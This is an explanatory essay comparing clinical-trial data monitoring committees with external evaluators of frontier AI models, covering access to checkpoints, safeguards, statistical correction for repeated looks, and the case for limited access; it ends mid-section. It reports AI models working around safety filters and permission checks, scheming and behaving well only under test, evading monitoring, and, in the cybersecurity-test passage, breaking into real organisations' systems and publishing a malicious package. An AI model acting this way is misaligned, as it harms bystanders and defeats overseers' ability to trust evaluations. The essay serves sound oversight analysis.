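# What outside evaluators need to see to judge whether an AI model is safe

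## What data monitoring committees and AI evaluators do

External AI evaluators are people and organisations that test a company's AI models, or check its claims about their safety, without working for the company. They mostly focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which come from a small number of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To judge whether such a model is safe, an evaluator needs access to the model, sometimes in versions the public never gets, and to the developer's records of how it behaved. The developer mostly decides how much of this to share. Because the public can't see the evidence, it has little means of checking the evaluator's conclusions.

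Medicine has a similar problem. A company that tests a new drug on patients owns the results, has a lot of money at stake, and for sound scientific reasons keeps the results confidential until the trial is over. But someone has to notice if the drug is killing people during the trial. In many trials, a data monitoring committee independent of the company reviews the results as they come in and advises whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Such committees date from the 1960s, and their working rules are much more settled than any in AI evaluation.

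### How a trial and its committee work

A randomised trial assigns each patient to a treatment at random. The groups being compared are called arms, and one arm might take the drug while the other takes a placebo. The sponsor is the company or public body that runs and pays for the trial. Patients, and usually their doctors, are blinded, which means they don't know who is in which arm, so their expectations can't bias what they report. Results build up over months or years, and the protocol (the trial's written plan) may include an interim analysis of the results so far.

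*Effect of high-dose intravenous vitamin C on organ support-free days*, the protocol for a placebo-controlled trial in severe acute pancreatitis, describes a fairly ordinary arrangement. Statisticians from outside the study team do a single interim analysis when about half the participants have completed the main assessment, and the investigators stay blind to the results until the end. The trial uses O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, a standard correction for looking at the data more than once. If statisticians applied the usual 5 percent significance test at half-way and again at the end, a useless treatment would have roughly an 8 percent chance of looking different from placebo in at least one of the tests. The boundaries bring that chance back to 5 percent by making the early test much stricter. With one interim analysis at half-way, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this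 large if the treatment did nothing) has to be below about 0.005 at that point, and below about 0.048 at the end.

Someone needs to see a trial's results by arm because the total number of patients harmed may not show whether the drug is responsible. Suppose that 30 of the 2,000 older patients in a trial have had heart attacks, which are common at their age anyway. If 15 of the 30 were on the drug and 15 on placebo, there is little to worry about, but if 24 were on the drug and 6 on placebo, there is an urgent problem. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes heart attacks in an older population among its examples. The FDA also wants the committee to see whether the drug is working, since a given amount of harm may be acceptable from a drug that saves lives and unacceptable from one that does nothing.

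Most committees consist of clinicians from the relevant specialty, people with experience of running trials, and a biostatistician. For unusually risky trials, the FDA suggests adding a medical ethicist. The sponsor or the trial's steering committee generally picks the members, who should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor beyond their fee and no other role in the trial. People with well-known strong opinions about the treatment are usually ruled out too. A committee can be very small. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a protocol for a trial of stopping antibiotics, describes a committee of two clinicians and a statistician, who meet after 40, 100 and 200 patients have finished.

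The committee's report often comes in two parts. The sponsor can read the open part, which covers recruitment, dropouts and data quality. The closed part gives the outcomes by treatment arm, and only the committee and the statistician who prepared it should see it. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), a US partnership that works to improve how trials are run, recommends that committees have all the accumulating data by arm from the day the trial starts. It also says committees may ask for extra analyses without telling the sponsor.

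Usually the recommendation is to carry on as planned. But a committee can also advise:

- a change, such as a lower dose, tighter entry criteria or a new warning to participants;
- a pause in enrolment while somebody resolves an uncertainty;
- stopping altogether, because the drug is doing harm, because it has clearly worked, or because the trial has almost no chance of showing anything.

A data monitoring committee discloses as little as it can beyond its advice. In the antibiotics trial, it tells the steering committee "continue" or "discontinue" and shares none of the interim results.

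The committee only advises, and the sponsor decides. If they can't agree, CTTI recommends that the sponsor send its decision, its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to the regulators and to the ethics boards that oversee the trial. FDA rules require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. The good clinical practice guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) says only that sponsors may consider one.

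### How a frontier model reaches the public

A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Along the way, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments that it can run and test. The developer may also make a helpful-only model, a version without the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can use this version to find out what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

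Safeguards are whatever limits the harm. Refusal training is a safeguard that changes the model itself. Others sit around the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers and monitoring that looks for misuse. The product people casually call "the model" is therefore a set of weights (the numbers fixed by training) plus a set of safeguards, and a developer can change the safeguards while keeping the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable went on general release with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos went to vetted users with looser ones. Anthropic describes Mythos inconsistently, in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none, and an evaluator with access to "Mythos 5.1" would want to know which description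 applies.

The developer's own staff do most of the testing before a model is released. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, staff usually first assess whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability, such as being able to give real help with building a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer then typically publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and test results. Some developers also write a risk report, which is an argument about how much risk their models pose, with supporting evidence. The public may get a redacted version.

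A developer's staff often use a model before anyone outside the company can, which produces logs and incident records. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs monitored. An outsider with a week of access to the finished model would be unlikely to see something that rare. The developer's internal results consist of these logs and records and its own tests and analyses.

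### Who the evaluators are and when they come in

Most external evaluation happens shortly before release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, is best known for measuring what AI agents can do on a computer by themselves. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (presumably one with guardrails off; METR doesn't define the word). OpenAI also let METR read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims.

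METR also reviews risk reports. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Besides testing models, METR has tested companies' ability to notice problems, by looking for weaknesses in the systems they use to monitor their own AI agents. It lists two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Each lasted three weeks and found new vulnerabilities.

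Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose). It focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend and hides that it is doing so. Scheming is hard to test for because a model that is good at telling when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave well only during the test. Apollo now argues for embedded evaluators, who would work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

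Two government bodies do similar testing. The UK's AI Security Institute examines, before and after release, how models could be misused in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, how they act autonomously, how they affect society, and how strong their safeguards are. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, describes testing in tiers. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including the write-up. If the results are worrying, evaluators do more manual testing, and in serious cases experts spend several weeks trying to draw out harmful behaviour. The most thorough tier can include "human uplift" studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with AI help and with existing tools such as internet search. Of everything AI evaluators do, these studies are the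 closest to a clinical trial with separate treatment groups. The institute thought the science was too new for evaluators to certify any system as safe.

Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

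Anthropic says that external testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, which gives testers much less power than a veto would. Their access also depends largely on companies' willingness to grant it, since Apollo Research describes companies as having given outside organisations pre-release access voluntarily.

### Where the two line up

The trial guidance was written for drugs and medical devices, so the pairings below are analogies, and none is exact.

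| In a clinical trial | In AI evaluation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Interim analyses | Tests of checkpoints | The drug stays the same between looks; the model changes |
| Results by arm | Results with and without safeguards | Arms are groups of patients; safeguards are settings around, or changes to, one model |
| Trial data | Internal results | CTTI recommends full access for committees; developers choose what evaluators get |
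| Committee charter | Engagement terms | Sponsor and committee agree a charter before the first patient enrols; engagement terms have no common form |

The second row matters most for the argument, I should think, to anyone deciding what evaluators need.

A low rate of harmful answers from the finished product might mean that the model can't do much harm, or that it easily could but a filter blocks its harmful answers. These cases call for different precautions, and evaluators can't tell them apart from the rate alone. Similarly, a data monitoring committee can't tell from a total of 30 heart attacks whether a treatment raises the risk until it sees how many occurred in each arm of the trial.

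The table also leaves out a difference in who has more information. In a trial, the committee knows more than the sponsor's decision-makers, who stay blinded because knowing the interim results could bias how they run the trial. In AI, the developer can look at everything it has, while the evaluator sees only part of it. Secrecy in AI also has a different purpose, which is to protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details from spreading. An argument that justifies access for committees may therefore need reworking for evaluators.

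### What is in dispute

One dispute is over which versions of a model evaluators should get, and when. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. But Apollo concedes that close inspection of the later stages of training would expose some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world.

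The disagreement over safeguards is about how much detail to give evaluators. An evaluator who knows how a filter works can look for weaknesses more efficiently, but so could an attacker who obtained the same description. The Frontier Model Forum raises this risk and favours giving assessors only the minimum information they need.

METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the opposite about internal results. METR worried that future models might look better behaved only because they had learned to evade monitoring. It held that nobody can rule this out in a traditional pre-release evaluation without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A developer could instead offer an attestation, which is a formal statement that a claim is true, without the underlying evidence. Whether that is enough depends on the claim and on how much one trusts the developer.

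Evaluators already keep much of what they learn confidential. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Publishing findings is harder. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

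The last issue is who controls the evaluator. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them and depends on their consent for that access. Trial sponsors usually choose and pay their committees and can overrule them, so medicine doesn't offer a model of perfect independence. CTTI recommends that a sponsor who overrules its committee explain the decision to a regulator. It is an open question whether a developer that releases a model over an evaluator's objection should also have to explain its decision to anyone.

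## How monitoring committees came to see results hidden from everyone else

In early randomised trials, investigators or their funders usually watched the results as they came in, and many other people often knew them too (Ellenberg, 2012, *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*). Nobody had settled how large a difference between the arms should stop a trial. Investigators fairly often stopped as soon as the difference reached ordinary statistical significance, which made false positives more likely and the results less believable.

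### From the Greenberg report to the current rules

By the early 1960s, some clinical trials had committees to watch the results. Most were large trials across many hospitals, funded by federal agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and they tested treatments meant to keep people alive or prevent heart attacks. In 1967, an outside group advising the NIH recommended to what was then the National Heart Institute that a formal committee review the data during a trial. Its report became known as the Greenberg report, after Bernard Greenberg, the biostatistician who chaired the group.

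The FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001) gives the group's reasoning. Someone had to look at the results during the trial to keep patients safe, but the people who designed or ran the trial might not be objective about what they saw. The FDA's 2024 account of the group's report adds that those people should not see unblinded data. The 2001 account doesn't say this, so the secrecy may come more from later practice than from Greenberg's group.

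NIH adopted the advice in its heart trials, according to *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017). The best known of these trials is the Coronary Drug Project, which began recruiting in 1966 and compared five drug treatments with a placebo in 8,341 men who had had a heart attack. Three of the treatments, two doses of oestrogen and a thyroid-type drug called dextrothyroxine, were stopped early, between 1970 and 1973, after interim results pointed to harm with no offsetting benefit.

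Clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug in the same trial, showed the opposite danger. In several early analyses, the men on clofibrate were doing significantly better than the men on placebo, by the usual 5 percent test. The trial continued, and after five years about 20 percent of the clofibrate group had died, against 21 percent of the placebo group, a difference chance could easily explain.

Drug companies were slower to adopt committees, which became common in their trials only in the 1990s. The FDA attributed the change partly to companies running more trials with death or serious illness as the outcome, and partly to joint trials with government agencies, which often insisted on a committee. Scientists had also become more aware of how misleading a trial's results could be if it stopped early.

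The FDA issued final guidance on committees in 2006 and a draft replacement in February 2024. The draft covers practices that developed in between, such as a single committee overseeing all the trials of one product. *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), from Advarra, a company that runs committees for sponsors, described the draft at the end of July as neither final nor in effect. No final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a running list that reaches 20 October 2026. So the 2006 guidance still stands, and sponsors don't have to follow most of it.

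ICH writes common standards for drug regulators in the US, Europe, Japan and elsewhere. It adopted the current version of its good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), in January 2025, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2025). A second guideline, E20, covers adaptive trials, whose protocols allow planned changes based on the results so far, such as dropping a dose that isn't working. ICH released a draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The FDA's list up to October 2026 has no final version of E20.

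Adaptive trials put committees in an awkward position, because someone who has seen the results for each arm has to say whether a planned change should go ahead. The FDA would allow either the monitoring committee or a separate adaptation committee to do this. Either committee should apply an existing plan, and not look for things to change once it knows which arm is ahead.

The evidence for all these rules is weaker than their confident tone might suggest. The CTTI recommendations came from a survey of 143 committee members and organisers, focus groups with 43 people, and a two-day meeting of 54 experts. *Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017) also reports the views of an expert panel, whose members had served on committees for hundreds of trials. Neither group measured whether trials that follow the rules turn out better than trials that don't.

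### Who sees what

A committee's meetings, like its reports, are usually split into open and closed parts. The sponsor, the investigators and sometimes FDA staff can attend the open session, which may also cover relevant outside news, such as the results of a similar trial. Only the committee and its statistician attend the closed session. Fleming and colleagues prefer to start with a closed session, to make it clear that the committee, not the sponsor, is in charge of the meeting.

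The FDA's 2024 draft also deals with several other groups that handle trial data. Put together, its recommendations for a blinded trial look roughly like this:

| Group | What it sees while the trial is running |
|---|---|
| Sponsor and steering committee | Totals for the whole trial, without outcomes by arm |
| Site monitors, who check records at the hospitals | Individual patients' records, without their arm |
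| Adjudicators, who decide whether an event really was, say, a heart attack | The records of that event, without the patient's arm |
| Ethics boards | Generally blinded data, plus significant news such as the committee's recommendations |
| A separate safety-reporting team, if there is one | Harms by arm, but not whether the drug is working |
| Data monitoring committee and its statistician | Harms and benefits by arm |
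| FDA | The charter, if it asks; after the trial, the committee's records and the data behind each interim analysis, if it asks |

Ellenberg points out that staff from US government agencies kept attending closed sessions of trials their agencies were funding, long after companies had accepted that they couldn't do the same in their own trials. Some people would hide from the committee which treatment each arm received, so that it compares "A" with "B", but Fleming and colleagues' panel rejected this.

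The main reason to keep the sponsor blinded is that it may need to change the trial while it is running. Trials can last for years, and in that time a rival drug might reach the market or a better diagnostic test might appear, so the sponsor may have good reasons to alter who can join or what the trial measures. Suppose it wants to stop recruiting patients over 75. Outsiders can accept its stated reasons if it doesn't know how those patients are doing, but if it knows the drug is failing in that group, nobody can tell how much this influenced the decision, and no statistical correction will fix that. The FDA even worried that facial expressions and body language could reveal the results.

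A sponsor also has a commercial interest in not knowing the interim results. The FDA noted in 2001 that blinding protects a company from pressure to disclose results too soon, including pressure from securities law. But companies sometimes want an early indication of the results, for example before deciding whether to build a factory. The FDA discouraged this, but suggested that sponsors who felt they had to look submit written questions with yes-or-no answers, such as whether the trial's chance of success was above some threshold. It said the people who got the answers should avoid further involvement in managing the trial.

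The committee's charter states what the committee is for and which recommendations it can make. It also covers who attends which session, who prepares the reports and how everyone keeps them confidential. The FDA wants every member to have agreed to the charter by the first interim analysis at the latest. Otherwise people could write the rules after learning whom the rules would favour.

People disagree about how detailed a charter should be. Fleming and colleagues complain that charters have become long and legalistic. Some limit the number of meetings or confine the committee to safety data, which stops it from weighing harm against benefit. Advarra is more concerned about gaps, since a team whose charter doesn't cover a problem may have to invent a procedure in the middle of a crisis. A charter can address both concerns by being strict about who may see the results and flexible about what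 the committee may request. CTTI's sample charter roughly does this. It has sections on confidentiality and disagreements, and it gives the committee an explicit right to extra analyses and unscheduled meetings.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Clofibrate's early success in the Coronary Drug Project shows what can happen when people keep checking a trial. Researchers usually compare two arms by dividing the difference between them by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. The result is called z. If a treatment does nothing, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to +1.96 about 5 percent of the time. So one test at the end of a trial has about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an apparent difference where there is none.

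Suppose a committee looks five times, after each fifth of the data, and would stop the trial the first time z falls outside that range. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 14 percent, nearly three times the 5 percent the investigators expect. It would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, if the looks were independent, but it is lower because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones. With 20 looks, the chance would be about 25 percent.

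The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (the Fleming of the 2017 panel) published their correction, the one in the pancreatitis trial's protocol, in 1979. With five equally spaced looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the critical value of z at look number k is:

2.04 × √(5/k)

This gives 2.04 × √5, or 4.56, at the first look and 2.04 at the last, which is only slightly stricter than the ordinary 1.96. The table shows all five values and those for alpha spending, a more flexible method explained below.

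| Look | Share of data | Chance of a false alarm so far, using 1.96 every time | O'Brien–Fleming critical z | Equivalent p-value | Alpha-spending critical z | Alpha spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 4.88 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 3.36 | 0.08% |
| 3 | 60% | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.008 | 2.68 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 12.6% | 2.28 | 0.023 | 2.29 | 2.4% |
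| 5 | 100% | 14.2% | 2.04 | 0.041 | 2.03 | 5.0% |

In an invented example, a trial will eventually have 1,000 patients in each arm. At the first look, there are 200 in each, and 40 have died on placebo and 25 on the drug. That gives a z of about 2.03, so a naive committee would announce that the drug saves lives. Under the O'Brien–Fleming limits, the committee would have to continue the trial unless 9 or fewer patients had died on the drug.

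By the final look, 200 patients have died on placebo. The drug would pass an ordinary test with 166 deaths or fewer, and the corrected test with 164 or fewer. In exchange for that two-death difference, the committee gets four early chances to catch a dramatic effect. An alternative from the statistician Stuart Pocock uses the same critical value, 2.41, at all five looks, which makes stopping early much easier but sets a stricter threshold at the end.

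O'Brien and Fleming's method assumes that the committee fixes the number and spacing of its looks in advance. Real committees sometimes need to meet at short notice. Gordon Lan and David DeMets dealt with this in 1983 by treating the 5 percent (statisticians call it alpha) as a budget to spend over the course of the trial. A formula sets how much of the budget may have gone by the time any given share of the data is in. A common version, which behaves much like the O'Brien–Fleming limits, is:

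alpha spent by time t = 4 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)]

Here t is the share of the data collected so far, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At each look, the committee's statistician calculates how much of the budget has become available since the previous look, then finds the critical value that uses up that amount. If the committee wants an extra look half-way through, the formula allows about 0.3 percent to be used by then, and the statistician adjusts the later critical values. The guarantee no longer holds if the committee chooses when to look because of a trend it has already seen.

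Committees treat these limits as guidelines. If the drug has crossed the limit for benefit but a worrying side effect has turned up, the committee may want the trial to continue until it can weigh the benefit against the harm. It can also recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence than it would need for benefit, which the FDA considers usually appropriate. But checking for many harms creates its own multiple-testing problem, because a committee that compares the arms on 100 kinds of side effect should expect about five to look significant by chance, even if the drug is harmless.

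Statisticians still argue about whether trials should ever stop early for benefit. Trials that do tend to exaggerate how well the treatment works, since they stop when the results look especially good. Defenders reply that the bias is small and correctable, and that it is hard to justify giving people a placebo just to get a slightly better estimate of a life-saving effect. Ellenberg thinks a committee should generally stick to the limits it agreed to. If its members would refuse to believe a result that crossed a limit, they should have asked for a stricter one at the start, which seems right.

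### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A sponsor blinded to its trial's results has a selfish reason to let the monitoring committee see everything, because it has no other proper way to learn whether its drug is doing harm. An AI developer can see its own results, so it can usually manage without an outside evaluator, though one may give it credibility or a useful second opinion.

Evaluators therefore can't argue for access on the grounds that no one else is allowed to look. They can still use Greenberg's original argument that people who have built something and want it to succeed are poor judges of whether it is going wrong. This argument applies to developers at least as well as to trial investigators.

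Trial monitors also have a specific question to answer, such as whether fewer people die on the drug than on placebo, and the O'Brien–Fleming limits control the chance of a false alarm on that question. AI evaluators often look for faults that nobody has described yet, usually without a control group, and they worry more about missing a fault than about raising a false alarm. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, an evaluator would need to check about 30,000 outputs and recognise the behaviour when it appeared.

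In drug trials, the FDA distinguishes events like heart attacks, which have to be compared between treatment groups to tell whether the drug is causing them, from a few rare conditions where a single case can suggest that the drug is responsible. One of these is agranulocytosis, a severe drop in certain white blood cells. An AI model deliberately disabling its own monitoring is more like the rare conditions. One well-documented case would be alarming whatever the rate, so an evaluator may learn more from the full record of that incident than from a table of averages.

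Repeated looks can still mislead in AI, but often in the opposite direction, because a developer wants its model to pass. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5 percent of the time, and a developer runs the test on five versions of its model and reports only the best result. If all five versions are dangerous and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is about 23 percent. An evaluator who sees only the passing result can't correct for this without knowing how many attempts there were.

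Evaluation awareness is another problem. Patients in a trial may well behave differently because they know they are in one, perhaps by taking their pills more reliably. But this happens in both arms, so it doesn't by itself create a difference between them. Tests of an AI model have no second arm that would expose a model behaving well only because it recognises the test. More testing of the same kind won't help either. Evaluators could learn a lot from thirty thousand clean answers about how the model behaves in tests, but perhaps very little about how it behaves in actual use. This worries METR and Apollo Research.

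A drug company can't sell a new drug in the US without the FDA's approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a similar system for frontier AI, traces this power to a disaster in 1937. A company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and amendments in 1962 also required trials of whether the drug worked. For about 30 years before monitoring committees became common in industry trials, companies had needed results that would satisfy the FDA.

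That gives the committee's advice more force. A sponsor can reject a recommendation to stop a trial, but it will later want approval from the FDA, which can ask for the committee's minutes. If the recommendation concerned certain serious harms, the sponsor must also investigate whether it has to report them to the FDA. The sponsor also has a reason to accept not seeing the results during the trial, since evidence that it had looked could make an expensive trial worthless.

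*Certified Safe* described safety testing before release as voluntary for American AI developers in 2024. Lawmakers have added some duties since then, but US developers, unlike drug companies, still don't need approval to release their products. If a developer refuses an evaluator access or ignores the findings, the evaluator can often do little except tell the public, and may need the developer's permission even for that.

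## The case for limited access

A developer may limit an evaluator's access for better reasons than fear of bad publicity. Its models are expensive to build, some of them could help criminals, and showing anything to outsiders makes a leak more likely. Few developers want to keep evaluators out altogether. Developers usually argue that access should depend on the question the evaluator has to answer, and that evaluators can answer many questions by testing only the system the public will use.

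### Matching access to the question

The fullest statement of this view is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes what the Forum's member companies do or are considering. It treats outside assessments as a complement to the developer's own testing. In its account, the developer's staff know the model best, and outsiders check parts of the staff's work, try their own methods or supply missing expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly says outside evaluations provide "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

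Evaluators need different access for different jobs. Someone checking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon, or just general knowledge of microbiology, needs the questions and scoring rules and may never use the model. Someone re-running a developer's test needs the exact prompts and a model nearly identical to the one the developer tested. The Frontier Model Forum expects most re-runs to focus on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. People trying to break the safeguards need a model with realistic safeguards, a list of known weaknesses so they don't waste time rediscovering them, and a clear statement of what the model shouldn't do. For open-ended testing, the Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, though a version with less safety training might help.

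The best argument for limiting evaluators to the public version is that it is the one people will use. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether ordinary users can get a chatbot to help them make a weapon. An evaluator makes 3,000 attempts of the kind users might make, and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed, without knowing anything about how the model works. Testing a version without refusals would not show how often users would succeed with the public one.

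But the estimate covers only attempts like those the evaluator made. A determined attacker looks for the rare prompt that works, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release.

### Theft of models and designs

A frontier model's weights are computer files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who obtained the files could run the model without paying to train it and could remove its refusals, and the developer could not recall it.

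In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort the security threats into seven categories and rate how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including developers and evaluators.

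| Threat | What happens | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or training an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger | Not rated | Not rated | High |
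| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake makes sensitive material public | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone gets hold of an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access that should have ended stays open | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real-world examples don't involve evaluators. For instance, OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of training a model on answers from OpenAI's models, obtained through the ordinary interface that OpenAI sells to customers. They also find that sharing evaluation data and results is among the least risky kinds of access overall, although they rate the danger of accidental exposure as high. So security is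 a fairly weak reason for a developer to withhold its test results.

The case for limited access is stronger for some information that looks harmless, such as output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Most users see only the token it picks. Evaluators may also want the probabilities, which show how close the model came to answering differently.

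But the model calculates these scores, perhaps 100,000 of them, from a much smaller set of internal numbers. The scores therefore can't vary independently, and how they vary together depends partly on the model's dimensions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators could use the probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Those details would be useful to a competitor, though they fall far short of a copy of the model.

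### Dangerous knowledge and dangerous models

Tests for dangerous abilities produce records that can themselves be dangerous. A full transcript of a biological weapons test might discuss particular pathogens or show how to get past a safeguard. Access to the model can also be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could ask a helpful-only version for help with a cyberattack.

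Honest evaluators can also lose control of a model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models' hacking abilities. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The models lacked the filters that would normally have blocked this, because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do.

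The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times that month, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

These incidents support the hazard argument better than any worry about leaked transcripts does, because they show that giving evaluators a less restricted model can harm bystanders. But nobody leaked a secret, and developers can make the same mistakes in their own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its internal test environments also had faulty settings that models used, though without compromising any outside system. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under stricter rules. It admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations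 above all".

Outside scrutiny may even have reduced the hazard. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, and from them learned of a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

### Rivals, staff time and release dates

METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes test models from competing developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, such evaluators could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one company to another. For example, an evaluator might know that one company spent six months on a training method and gave up. If a rival's engineer mentions the same idea over lunch, the evaluator's expression could hint that it didn't work, and a confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce against that kind of disclosure.

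This worry is serious for training methods, but much less so for a model's score on a hacking test. Limiting each evaluator to one developer would address it, but an evaluator with a single client can't easily risk upsetting that client. The Frontier Model Forum also says that few organisations can do this work well, so there aren't enough evaluators for each developer to have its own.

Outside testing also takes staff time. Someone has to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise, and the people who know how to do this are presumably busy just before a release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If testing couldn't start earlier, meeting the EU figure would have delayed that release by more than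 three weeks. The developer might also keep changing the model during a longer test, so the evaluators' conclusions would be about a version that nobody will use.

The Frontier Model Forum says that thorough replication has "real costs" but gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much developers save by refusing it. Deeper access doesn't always take more staff time, either. Switching on output probabilities for a week may well take less than supervising a month of ordinary queries.

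### What these arguments leave open

Theft, hazard, rivalry and cost are all reasons to be careful about granting access. They justify protecting it with contracts, security checks and secure systems, and may sometimes justify refusing it. But even good reasons for refusing access don't show that an evaluator can reach a sound verdict without it.

Drug trials limit how many people see the interim results, but the monitoring committee sees them because it needs them to judge the drug's safety.

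Matching access to the question seems right for narrow questions about the public product. But it can't settle whether a model would be dangerous if its filters failed, or whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that safety training often changes a model only superficially, leaving harmful abilities within reach. It also warns that documents describe how a system should work, which may not be how it actually works. It adds that reviewers often find safety claims that wrongly treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Charnock and colleagues say that testing through inputs and outputs alone has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and hidden triggers.

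An evaluator with access only to the public system can accurately report that two weeks of attempts failed to get dangerous help from it. That result is useful, but it becomes misleading if the developer presents it as a finding that the model is safe.

### The comparison with auditors

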